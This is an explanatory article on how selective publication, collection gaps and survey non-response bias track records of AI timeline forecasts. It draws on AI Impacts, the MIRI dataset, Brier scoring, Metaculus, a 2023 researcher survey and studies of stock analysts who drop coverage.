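# Selective publication and bias in track records of AI forecasts

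## What is a track record of AI forecasts, and how can it mislead?

A track record of AI forecasts consists of the dated forecasts that a person or group has made about artificial intelligence, compared with what happened. Governments, companies and researchers use such records to judge how fast AI will advance and whose judgement deserves weight. Much of the interest is in timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, such as being able to do most human work. Published timelines are a sample of the timelines that people hold. The sample is biased if a forecast's content affects whether or when its holder publishes it, an effect called selective publication.

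Short-timeline forecasters expect a given level of AI sooner than most people do, and long-timeline forecasters expect it later. Older writing calls them optimists and pessimists, which can be misread as describing how they feel about AI. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, a page from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, describes researchers who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's) as about two decades "more optimistic" than other AI researchers, meaning that the dates they predict are that much earlier. Someone who expects AI in five years and dreads it is an optimist in this usage.

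### The forms of a forecast

One belief about the arrival of human-level AI can appear in print in three forms:

| Form | The same belief |
|---|---|
| A single year | Human-level AI will arrive in 2042. |
| A probability by a date | There is a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2034. |
| A distribution over dates | 10% by 2030, 25% by 2034, 50% by 2042, 75% by 2060, 90% by 2090, and 10% for later or never. |

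When a forecast gives only a year, readers can't tell what probability the forecaster attached to it. AI Impacts notes that one person may predict the year by which human-level AI is more likely than not, and another the year by which it seems almost certain. Someone with the belief shown in the table would answer 2042 if asked for the year with even odds and 2090 if asked for the year with 90% confidence.

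A 25% chance that human-level AI will arrive by 2034 is also a 75% chance that it will not. A statement that AI will not have reached some level by a given date is a reverse prediction. The positive and negative versions of a forecast carry the same information, but a reader looking for predictions of AI will notice the positive one more easily.

Distributions preserve the most information and take the most work to collect. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, combined answers from 289 people into a single curve, which gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Other forecasts are calculated. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) lists extrapolations from benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), trends in computing power, and models of AI performance checked against past data. The usual method is to choose an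 indicator, estimate how fast it changes, and calculate when it will cross a threshold.

A forecast needs to define the event it predicts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports predictions collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organization RAND, cites this 69-year gap as a warning about definitions.

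### Resolution, calibration and the Brier score

Resolution is the decision, made by applying a written criterion, about whether a forecast event has happened. On Metaculus, an online platform that scores thousands of forecasters, only administrators can resolve a question. They can resolve it as Yes or No, as Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, or as Annulled if an assumption behind the question has failed. Nobody receives a score for an Ambiguous or Annulled question. When a question asks for a date, the event may not happen by the last date offered. For example, a question about the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster resolved as later than March 29, 2022, the last date offered, because no booster had flown by then. Statisticians call such an outcome censored, meaning that the true date is known only to fall after a certain point.

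Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked 85 rain forecasts this way at the U.S. Weather Bureau. When forecasters gave rain less than a 20% chance, it rained 7% of the time. When they gave it 80% or more, it rained only half the time, so they were far too sure of rain.

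The same paper introduced what is now the Brier score. In its common modern form, for yes-or-no events, it is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better. For a forecast of 70%:

- the event happens: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- the event does not happen: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

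Someone who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25. Brier's original version adds up the errors for every possible outcome, so for a question with two outcomes, such as whether it will rain, it runs from 0 to 2. Scores from different publications can be compared only if they use the same scale.

Good calibration alone is a modest achievement. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42 on his scale, where lower is better. The real forecasts, which distinguished wet occasions from dry ones, scored 0.19.

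The Brier score also rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening can expect a score of 0.21 if they report 70%, and a worse 0.25 if they report 90%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. A proper rule encourages people to be honest once they have decided to forecast, but it doesn't encourage them to share forecasts they would rather keep private.

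Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a different proper rule, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For a distribution over dates, Metaculus takes the logarithm of the probability curve's height at the true date, so a single resolution is enough to score the whole curve. Neither rule can score a forecast that gives only a year until someone decides what probability the forecaster had in mind.

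### From belief to score

A forecast is scored only if somebody holds it, somebody publishes it, a collector records it, and somebody resolves it. It can drop out at any of these four steps.

Many people never form a forecast definite enough to write down. A researcher who thinks human-level AI is far off may have no year in mind and would have to make one up if asked.

People who do have a view may keep it to themselves (a withheld forecast) or publish it long after forming it (a delayed forecast). A delayed forecast is missing from any collection compiled in the meantime. Withholding and delay need not bias a record if they affect all views equally, but AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons to expect that forecasts of early dates reach the public more often than forecasts of late ones.

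People who collect forecasts can also leave some out. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analyzed a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had built by searching the literature back to the 1950s. It held 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 counted as timelines. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each timeline to one "median AI" date, discarding whatever else its author had conveyed about uncertainty. They put scenarios, plans and general statements about the field in separate categories, and counted arguments that AI is impossible as general statements. This is a sensible way to sort a literature, but it means that someone who thinks AI will never arrive, which is the longest possible timeline, contributes no date.

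Predictions that something will not happen by a given date are especially easy to leave out of a track record. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor has bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that by 2029 no machine will have passed the Turing test, which tests whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. AI Impacts found that the dataset of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) listed Kurzweil's prediction but not Kapor's, although both men had staked money on the same date. AI Impacts has since tried to remove errors of this kind.

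A collection can also include a forecast that nobody made. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early predictions to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project and reports that Minsky denied having said this and later called the quotation made up.

A track record of AI forecasts includes only questions that have resolved, so it leaves out those that turned out to be ambiguous and those not yet due. Between December 2018 and December 2019, Metaculus and the AI Index ran a tournament that received 2,700 predictions on 100 questions about AI. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), the community's average Brier score was 0.146, better than an uninformed forecaster would get. That score leaves out the many questions that had not yet resolved, and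 questions that resolve early may favor one side.

### What people believe and who has been right

Readers use these records to learn what informed people believe about the future of AI, or to learn whose forecasts have come true. A fair sample of current opinion is enough for the first purpose, even if no forecasts have resolved, but the second requires resolved forecasts, including the embarrassing ones. The survey by Grace and colleagues records opinion, so however well they sampled, it cannot show that any of the 2,778 respondents forecasts well.

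An invented example with three forecasters shows how a gap can make one answer unreliable without affecting the other. Each forecaster has named the year by which they see a 50% chance of human-level AI, and has also given probabilities for two nearer milestones, A and B. A did not happen by its deadline, but B did.

| | Even-odds year | Milestone A (did not happen) | Milestone B (happened) | Average Brier score |
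|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2032 | 90% | 80% | 0.425 |
| Tomas | 2045 | 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| Ingrid | 2070 | 20% | 30% | 0.265 |

Suppose Ingrid publishes her views on A and B but withholds the year she forecast. The median year drops from 2045 to between 2038 and 2039, and the gap between the earliest and latest dates shrinks from 38 years to 13. Readers are misled about what the group believes, even though the scores in the last column don't change.

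Suppose instead that all three publish everything, but a collector overlooks Ruth's forecast on milestone A. The median year is still 2045, but Ruth's average score improves from 0.425 to 0.04, which moves her from last place to first. If Ingrid had published nothing, both answers would have been worse, because readers would have missed the latest date and a forecaster who nearly tied for the best score.

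The best-known forecasts from AI's early history give a misleading picture of what the field believed. They are bold ones, such as Minsky's 1967 claim that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. But Muehlhauser recounts a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, in which 42% expected adult-human-level systems to take more than 50 years and only 27% expected them within 20. His colleagues' doubts don't change the fact that Minsky's forecast failed. Later collections also overrepresent some groups. Muehlhauser estimated that about 70% of one set of individual forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and the people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

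### Why timelines are a hard case

There is almost no record of accuracy for long-range AI timelines. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration," in a review that language models mostly drafted and human researchers then checked. AGI had not arrived when they wrote in early 2026, so no forecast of its date could have been confirmed as correct. Their heading "No resolved forecasts" goes slightly too far, because some forecasts have already proved wrong. In 1962, for example, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosive growth in science around 1978. Such failures don't show whether someone who says 2035 is a better guide than someone who says 2070.

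Short-range questions, such as whether a system will reach a given benchmark score by a given year, do get resolved, and many forecasters now have accuracy scores on them. Sarma and colleagues doubt that this skill carries over to long-range forecasts, since a person can be well calibrated on precise questions about the next year but badly calibrated on a vague question about events decades away. It is also unclear whether to give more weight to AI researchers' knowledge of the subject or to practiced forecasters' skill at forecasting, because there is no body of resolved long-range forecasts to compare them on.

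Opinion, by contrast, is plentiful. *Forecasting AI Progress* cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI made by 2018. Readers who lack scores rely instead on the spread of such predictions. For example, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that existing forecasts support a broad spectrum of timelines. Missing forecasts do not weaken this claim, because adding a forecast can widen a range but never narrow it.

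The median of a set of forecasts can shift because forecasters changed their minds or, at least in part, because different people were forecasting. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They rate specific dates as a weak signal, partly because there is no track record for them, but they rate the general movement toward earlier dates as a strong signal because surveys, prediction markets and models all show it. By strength they mean consistency and independence rather than predictive accuracy, and they acknowledge that the pools of participants are biased. They also used only public material, so their comparison could not include forecasts that people inside AI companies had withheld.

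## Why might people who expect slow progress publish less?

Around 2015, AI Impacts gave five reasons why people who expect human-level AI soon may publish their forecasts more often than people who expect it late. It argued from how people ordinarily behave. It knew of no compelling reason for late dates to get more publicity, unless they are late enough to be surprising. The table shows which step between holding a belief and having it scored each reason affects.

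| Reason | Step it affects | Which way it pushes the record |
|---|---|---|
| People say what they think others don't believe | Publishing | Toward unusual dates, early or late |
| Near events worry people more than distant ones | Publishing | Toward early dates |
| Collectors overlook reverse predictions | Collecting | Usually toward early dates |
| People discussing a period don't mention AI if they expect it later | Publishing | Toward early dates |
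| People who expect fast progress are likelier to enter the field | Forming a forecast | Toward early dates |

### Surprise and urgency

People often state a belief because they think others don't share it. AI Impacts points out that the phrase "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work," which probably doesn't reflect what most people think. AI forecasts tend to appear in books and articles whose authors want to interest readers, so a writer who expects AI at about the same time as everyone else has little reason to say so.

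By itself, this habit would make the record look too spread out rather than too early, since a forecast of 2200 can be as surprising as a forecast of 2030. It makes the record too early only when most of the surprising views are early ones, which is less likely now that the Metaculus median for AGI has moved to the early 2030s. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection on the online forum LessWrong, the blogger jessicata noticed a large cluster of people who expected very large effects from AI by 2030, and among them a skeptic's view is the surprising one.

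Some skeptics do publish forecasts in response to hype. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2023), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, explains that he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI, robotics and space travel on January 1, 2018, because he saw so much hype about these fields. His dates run to 2050, and he promised to review them every January until then.

The habit depends on what people think others believe, and they can be wrong about that. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computer systems with subjective experience, asked experts to guess their own group's median estimate of the chance that such systems would exist by 2040. Experts in AI research and policy guessed 32% on average, but the true median was 50%. A member of that group who put the chance at 40% would probably have thought their estimate was above the median, when it was below.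 *Futures with Digital Minds* suggests several explanations for the wrong guesses, including professional pressure against voicing short timelines. That pressure would push the published record toward late dates.

Urgency biases published forecasts toward early dates more consistently. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more cause for concern than someone who expects it in a hundred, and so is likely to talk about it more. AI Impacts adds that publishers probably prefer books with more alarming claims, so a book that forecasts a distant date may also be harder to publish.

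Impatience can also change what people forecast. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) examined Metaculus data and found that forecasters gave substantially inflated predictions for events that could happen early. The suggested cause is that a forecaster who bets on an early event may soon be proved right, while one who bets against it has to wait. A track record can therefore lean toward early dates even if everyone publishes.

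### Predictions that AI will not arrive

People who collect forecasts can miss a published prediction that AI won't reach a milestone by a given date. The MIRI dataset, for example, omits Kapor's side of his Turing test bet with Kurzweil. It was not hard to find, since the bet is worded as Kapor's prediction and the published rules, *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), give both men's positions side by side.

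Kapor's view is hard to record because it gives no date for AI. It is a censored forecast, which means only that AI will arrive after 2029 or never. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong describes how he assigned dates to the predictions in the collection. He used only years that people had predicted, or the midpoint of a range, and he had to judge whether a phrase such as "within thirty years" gave a range or an end date, so the same phrase could mean 15 years or 30. "Not within thirty years" has neither a predicted year nor a midpoint. The collection did include late forecasts that gave a year, among them Armstrong's own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he counted although he no longer stood by it.

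The dataset also contained several forecasts of exactly 70 years. AI Impacts traced them to a group whose members had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later, or never. The collectors recorded each "within 70 years" answer as a forecast of 70 years and ignored the other answers.

The result depends heavily on which year the question asks about. Suppose five people expect AI in 15 years, 40 years, 60 years, 120 years and never, so their median is 60 years. A collector who asks whether AI will arrive within 70 years, and records only the people who say yes, gets three forecasts of 70 years, ten years later than the true median. A collector who asks about 20 years gets one forecast of 20 years, which is 40 years too early. Both leave out the people with the longest timelines, but the first moves the remaining dates back by 10 to 55 years, while the second moves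 its one remaining date back by only five.

People who expect slow progress may never state that prediction, which makes it hard for even a careful collector of forecasts to recover. AI Impacts gives the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the 21st century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it because it will be part of the world they are describing. The five who expect it later will have no AI to describe, so nobody will count them as having made a prediction.

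If each author's date is the middle of their decade, the ten dates run from 2005 to 2095 and the median is 2050. The five that appear in print run from 2005 to 2045, with a median of 2025. The record is 25 years too early, although every author was honest and the collector missed nothing. The size of the error depends on the year the books are about:

| Subject of the books | Authors who mention AI | Median in print | Error |
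|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3 | 2015 | 35 years |
| 2050 | 5 | 2025 | 25 years |
| 2080 | 8 | 2040 | 10 years |

When beliefs are spread evenly over the century, as they are here, the error for books about year *T* is (2100 − *T*)/2, so books about the near future are the most misleading. If a book about 2030 never mentions human-level AI, that suggests its author doesn't expect it by then, but a collector can't tell whether the author expects it in 2040, in 2090 or never, or just forgot about it.

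### Who enters the field

AI Impacts' last reason is that people who expect rapid progress in AI have more reason to make a career of it. This effect doesn't depend on anyone staying silent. AI Impacts says a person's timeline depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as their general optimism and their understanding of the history of technology. If optimism draws people into the field, researchers will give earlier dates than randomly chosen people who had learned the same facts. The same selection can happen again when some AI researchers choose to specialize in AGI.

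Who enters the field affects a collection of forecasts only if some groups contribute more than their share, and they do. Of the 41 statements made since 2000 in the MIRI dataset, 16 came from AI researchers, 13 from AGI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from everyone else. Surveys don't solve the problem, because 80% of the surveys recorded by AI Impacts were aimed at AI or AGI researchers. Since both sources draw heavily on people in the field, AI Impacts' rough estimate that public statements give dates less than a decade earlier than surveys can't measure the whole effect.

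As expected, AGI researchers give dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers do. AI Impacts also found that AI researchers give dates several decades earlier than outsiders, though it had data on few outsiders. Even if selection contributes to these gaps, part of each may come from the people who stayed out, since a group that has lost its optimists will give later dates than it otherwise would.

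Researchers may also give earlier dates because they know more. AI Impacts concedes that this is hard to rule out, and treats the gaps as a probable upper limit on the bias. To separate the two explanations, someone would need to know what researchers expected before they joined the field, or wait to see which group was right.

### Later versions of the argument

The futurist Anders Sandberg suggested on Twitter that a similar "publication bias" affects predictions about technology in general. He was responding to a set of predictions that had expected events too early. Pessimists, he wrote, may think a technology is impossible or irrelevant and so not respond to requests for forecasts, or they may find their long timescales "so uncertain they are loath to state them."

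Uncertainty adds another reason to AI Impacts' list. Someone who expects AI in about five years may feel able to name a roughly correct year, while someone who thinks 2060 and 2150 are about equally plausible may feel that any single year would be misleading and prefer to say nothing. Sandberg's remark also implies that surveys can miss pessimists, since a person who ignores requests for forecasts may also ignore a questionnaire.

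*2023 in AI predictions*, an earlier collection by jessicata, shows how a collector can overlook forecasts of slow progress. Of its 22 entries, twelve have target dates no later than 2028 and only five have dates of 2043 or later. jessicata added at least three of those five after a reader complained that many people were predicting long timelines and asked why the list left them out. jessicata replied that long timelines had seemed like the default view and so hadn't stood out. AI Impacts suggests that people may publish what they think will surprise others, and collectors may likewise record what surprises them.

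The compiler also wanted specific, falsifiable predictions, but a quick search found none from Yann LeCun or Andrew Ng, two prominent AI researchers, that AGI would not arrive by a particular date. The reader objected that some experts gave AGI less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2027, which was as falsifiable as anything on the list. The objection is sound, because those experts would score terribly if AGI arrived in 2027. Another reader posted a median of about ten years after noticing that most of the entries fell within five. This is a small example of someone publishing a longer timeline because shorter ones had become so common.

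Forecasts of fast progress may also reach more people once published. Participants in an online discussion argued this about the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) and the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), both widely read. Each has its own website, and *AI 2027* also has elaborate animation and inspired a YouTube video. One participant thought outsiders would conclude that people who work on AI safety typically expect human-level AI between 2027 and 2029. One of the people behind *AI 2027* replied that a footnote on its front page had given their median dates as somewhat later than 2027. People who retell the scenario can easily leave out that footnote while repeating the year in the title.

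Another participant agreed that coverage leaned toward very short timelines but thought this was somewhat justified, because if AI is coming soon, people need to act now. The reply was that the spread of short forecasts doesn't depend on anyone working out how much attention they deserve, so they are unlikely to get the right amount.

These people were all arguing from what they had noticed, and none of them had counted the forecasters who stayed silent or compared how widely forecasts of fast and slow progress had spread.

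### Stock analysts who keep quiet

Decisions not to publish are easier to measure among stock analysts, because a company that an analyst ignores still publishes accounts and has a share price. Analysts at brokerage firms issue earnings forecasts and ratings, from "strong buy" to "strong sell," for the companies they cover. In *Self-selection and analyst coverage*, McNichols and O'Brien (1997) studied whether analysts' opinions of a company affect whether they cover it.

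They drew a random sample of analysts from a database running from July 1987 to December 1994. After they had removed duplicates, they had 523 analysts, 3,774 stocks and 13,258 pairings of an analyst with a stock. They treated a stock as newly added if it first appeared more than six months after the analyst did, and compared these stocks with others that the same analysts had already been covering. They made a similar comparison between stocks that analysts were about to drop and stocks that they went on covering. Sun and Liu (2010), in *Analysts' decision on initiating or discontinuing coverage and future firm performance*, reused the data and give the number of ratings of each kind, which work out as follows:

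| | Buy or strong buy | Hold | Sell or strong sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rating of a newly added stock | 68.7% | 28.9% | 2.4% |
| Later rating of a stock already covered | 49.2% | 41.2% | 9.6% |
| Last rating before the analyst dropped a stock | 39.6% | 49.7% | 10.7% |
| Rating of a stock the analyst went on covering | 56.8% | 35.3% | 7.8% |

Analysts rarely started covering a company with a recommendation to sell. Negative ratings were four times as common among stocks they already covered as among those they had just started covering. When they dropped a stock, their last rating was less favorable than their ratings of the stocks they kept.

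Newly added companies performed better than those analysts already covered, which suggests that their high first ratings were not just flattery meant to win over managers. Sun and Liu measured return on equity, a company's income divided by its shareholders' stake, over the first fiscal year to end after the rating. The median newly added company was 6.0 percentage points above the norm for its industry, compared with 4.35 points for companies already covered. Hong and Kubik do list conflicts of interest, along with cognitive bias and selection, among the explanations that researchers have offered for analysts' optimism. But Das, Guo and Zhang (2005), in *Analysts' Selective Coverage and Subsequent Performance of Newly Public Firms*, report that McNichols and O'Brien found no evidence of analysts inflating first ratings to please management. Even honest ratings could give too favorable a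 picture of companies in general.

*The Trouble with Good News* (1997), a Stanford Graduate School of Business press release about the study, reports that return on equity was lower for stocks that analysts dropped, and lower still for stocks that none of the sampled analysts covered. Downgrades also came more slowly than upgrades, with a median of 127 days between downgrades of a stock and 98 days between upgrades. *Analyst Pessimism and Forecast Timing (Digest Summary)* (Joshi, 2013) describes later research in which relatively pessimistic analysts tended to reveal their earnings forecasts later than their colleagues.

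Das and colleagues used gaps in analyst coverage to predict how companies would perform. They studied 4,082 companies that went public between 1986 and 2000, and estimated how many analysts each should have attracted, given its size, underwriters and other characteristics. They took a shortfall as a sign that analysts privately thought badly of the company. From the seventh to the 42nd month after going public, the companies with the least coverage relative to this estimate trailed similar firms by 8.0% a year. Those with the most coverage relative to the estimate beat similar firms by 0.7% a year.

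McNichols suggested several motives for the pattern. Analysts gain a reputation by picking stocks that do well. Any investor might buy a stock on good news, but only investors who already own it are likely to sell on bad news, so good news leads to more trades. Analysts also want to stay on good terms with managers, who supply information and may hire the analyst's firm for investment banking. The difference in audience has a rough parallel in AI, where a claim that machines will soon match people may interest far more readers than a claim that they won't.

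The other motives apply less well to AI forecasts. Most people who expect slow progress in AI have no client to offend, and the reasons AI Impacts gives for their silence are closer to lack of interest than to fear of losing business. It is also not obvious which AI forecasts count as bad news, since someone who dreads the technology may welcome a late date.

Unpublished AI forecasts are also harder to study than gaps in analysts' coverage. An analyst who thinks badly of one company will usually go on publishing about others, so only that company is missing from the analyst's record. A long-timeline forecaster who says nothing about AI may leave no record at all. McNichols and O'Brien could look up the companies that analysts had ignored and check their earnings a year later. Nobody has a list of the people who hold unpublished AI timelines, and if their dates fall in the 2070s, it will be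 decades before anyone can find out whether they were right.

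## Do public statements give earlier dates than surveys?

Even without a list of unpublished timelines, researchers can survey people about when they expect AI and compare the answers with dates that similar people have published unprompted. If the published dates are earlier, selective publication is a likely reason. AI Impacts made this comparison around 2015. Its figures are out of date, but the difficulties it ran into also affect any newer comparison.

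### Why answering differs from volunteering

People who write a book or article about when AI will arrive have usually decided that the forecast is worth the effort, but answering a survey takes little effort, so people need much less reason to do it. AI Impacts points out that people answer survey questions by default, so they don't need a surprising claim or a cause to promote. People who don't care about the subject may respond for other reasons, such as payment. Surveys are usually anonymous, which makes them less attractive to anyone who wants public credit for a bold view. Most respondents also agree to take part before they see the questions, so their opinion on any one question is unlikely to affect that decision.

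Surveys are also more likely than public statements to record predictions that AI will not arrive by a given date. If a questionnaire asks whether AI will arrive by 2060, the results include the people who answer "no" as well as those who answer "yes."

Because surveys and public statements both draw heavily on people in the field, comparing them can reveal only biases in who speaks up within a group. AI Impacts knew of no reason other than publication bias for the two to differ, so it treated the whole difference as an estimate of that bias.

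### The MIRI dataset and its two readings

For public statements, AI Impacts used the MIRI dataset, which Armstrong and Sotala had analyzed. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how AI Impacts cleaned the dataset, reducing it from 95 predictions to 65. AI Impacts removed duplicates, predictions that didn't seem to be about general AI, and repeat predictions that the same person had made within ten years. It also removed entries that came from biased collecting it couldn't correct, and a few results of large surveys that the collectors had entered as if each were one person's prediction. Keeping those survey results would have distorted a comparison between statements and surveys. Finally, AI Impacts added some predictions that the collectors had missed.

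Cleaning the dataset left the median of the dates that Armstrong and Sotala had assigned at 2030, but moved the mean from 2040 to 2046. The median is the better summary because a few extremely distant dates dominate the mean.

AI Impacts then read each statement in two ways. It looked for the earliest year by which the statement implied that AI was more likely than not to exist, and for the latest year by which the statement implied that AI was less likely than not to exist. Many statements supply only one of these years:

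| Statement | Earliest year with AI likely | Latest year with AI unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| AI will arrive in about 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
| AI will not be here by 2080 | None | 2080 |
| AI will obviously exist before 3000 | 3000 | None |

The median was 2037 for the earliest likely year and 2033 for the latest unlikely year. Both readings capture what a statement implies, which can be far from what the speaker believes. For example, the speaker in the last row probably expects AI long before 3000.

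AI Impacts compared statements with surveys by their earliest likely year. A pure reverse prediction, such as Kapor's side of the Turing test bet, has no such year, so the comparison excluded it. Excluding such predictions makes the public statements look earlier than they would if everyone who spoke had given a date.

### Seven comparisons from around 2015

AI Impacts sorted the people who had made statements since 2000 into artificial general intelligence (AGI) researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. It then matched each survey to the one or two groups its respondents most resembled. The surveys included Alexander Kruel's interviews, which AI Impacts split by type of researcher, and polls connected with two conferences, the 2009 AGI meeting AGI-09 and AI@50, which marked the field's fiftieth anniversary in 2006. Another survey came from the Future of Humanity Institute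 (FHI), then a research center at Oxford. AI Impacts labels the other two Klein and Bainbridge.

| Survey | Matching group | Median in statements | Median in survey | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel, AI researchers | Other AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| Kruel, AGI researchers | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI-09 | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| Bainbridge | Everyone else | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |
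| FHI | AGI researchers and everyone else | 2033 to 2062 | 2050 | Within range |
| Klein | Futurists and everyone else | 2030 to 2062 | 2050 | Within range |
| AI@50 | Other AI researchers and everyone else | 2051 to 2062 | 2056 | Within range |

A positive gap means that the survey gave a later date than the public statements, as we would expect if publication were selective. Three of the four exact gaps are positive. AI Impacts put the difference at "on the order of a decade" on its page about the dataset and at "less than a decade" on its page about publication biases. The four exact gaps average 9.75 years, which fits either phrase. AI Impacts offered the result only as a ballpark figure.

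The data may not support even a ballpark figure. The largest gap, +23 years for Bainbridge, depends on the median for "everyone else," a group of six people. The comparison uses 2062 for that median, but elsewhere on the same page AI Impacts gives 2101 as the group's median for statements since 2000. AI Impacts doesn't explain the difference, though it warns that it kept editing the dataset after writing the page. If 2101 is right, the Bainbridge gap becomes −16 years, and the average of the four gaps falls from 9.75 years to zero.

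The three surveys that fell within the expected range add little evidence, because the ranges are so wide. The FHI survey's median of 2050 was 17 years later than the AGI researchers' public statements and 12 years earlier than everyone else's. Without knowing how many respondents belonged to each group, nobody can tell whether the survey's median was earlier or later than expected.

AI Impacts considered Kruel's interviews to be somewhere between statements and surveys, and included them in both datasets. This overlap pulls the two medians together and hides part of any gap between statements and surveys.

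The true gap may be larger than the recorded dates suggest, because people who made public statements may have expected AI earlier than the dates recorded for them. Surveys often asked for the year when the respondent thought AI would become more likely than not, while a public statement may concern whatever year the speaker was discussing. Someone who expects AI by 2020 and is asked about 2060 will say that AI will exist by then, and the dataset will show 2060.

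The timing of the statements could have the opposite effect. In the MIRI dataset, people tended to place AI about the same distance away whenever they spoke, and the correlation between the year of a prediction and the predicted wait was only 0.13. If everyone always said that AI was 30 years away, people would predict 2034 in statements from 2004 and 2041 in a survey from 2011, a seven-year gap even if nobody had withheld anything. AI Impacts compared calendar years without adjusting for when people spoke.

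These errors bias the comparison in different directions, and nobody has measured how large each one is. The comparison is weak evidence that public statements gave earlier dates than surveys, and we can't use it to estimate how many years earlier.

### The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers

The forecasters' research area appears to have affected their dates more than whether they volunteered a forecast or answered a survey. Among public statements since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, reports that about 85% of the AGI researchers gave earlier dates than the median AI researcher. Expert panels usually include both groups, and she estimates that changing the mix may move a panel's median by around two decades.

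This gap is also based on few people, 13 in one group and 16 in the other. A colleague of Grace's sorted them quickly, using what he knew of the field and some web searches. He didn't think he had looked at their predicted dates beforehand, but he probably knew some of them already. AI Impacts hadn't checked whether the AGI researchers predicted earlier dates partly because they made their predictions earlier.

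Grace considers three explanations for the gap: selection, expertise, and the possibility that AGI researchers are overconfident about their own projects, as people often are. She concludes that the shape of each group's predictions can't show which explanation is right.

An invented example shows why. Suppose nine AI researchers expect human-level AI in 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90 years, giving a median of 50. Each explanation could produce a group of AGI researchers with a median of 30:

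| Explanation | What happens | Range of waits | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Every estimate shrinks by 40% | 6 to 54 years | 30 years |
| Selection | Only the five most optimistic people specialize in AGI | 10 to 50 years | 30 years |
| Expertise | Specialists know that the wait will be 20 to 40 years | 20 to 40 years | 30 years |

Only the spread differs, and a sample of 13 people is too small to estimate a group's spread well. Real groups would also show a mixture of the three effects. Grace found it hard to imagine that selection had no effect.

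How readers should treat AGI researchers' dates depends on which explanation is right. If the researchers know more, their dates deserve extra weight. If they are overconfident or selected for optimism, readers should discount or adjust their dates. The gap between public statements and surveys is hard to interpret for the same reason, since people who publish a forecast may have thought harder about the question than people who answer a questionnaire.

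### The 2023 survey and the people who didn't answer

A comparison for the present needs a more recent survey. The one that Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023 is a good candidate because it was large and they investigated who had failed to respond. Its median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The survey received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. Newer sources include a survey from 2024 and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

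A survey with a 15% response rate can also have a selection problem. If respondents split evenly between early and late views, the share of the whole group holding the early view could in principle be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%, depending on what the 85% who didn't respond think. Nothing suggests that the true share is near either extreme, but we can't rule that out from the number of respondents alone.

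Grace and colleagues tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they took part. They first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone. They also sent at least four reminders, and their emails described the topic only as "the future of AI progress." However, the emails linked to earlier surveys and named some of the organizers, so a recipient who followed the links could have worked out what the questions would be. On average, 96% of participants who saw a question answered it.

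They also looked up public information about random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. The two groups differed in several ways:

- People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as researchers overall.
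- People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as researchers overall.

This check covers the non-respondents' characteristics but not their views on AI. Grace and colleagues could test whether those characteristics were associated with earlier or later dates only among people who had answered. Most were not, but respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave dates 11 years earlier than everyone else. Because people in Asia responded somewhat less often, the survey's date of 2047 may be slightly too late.

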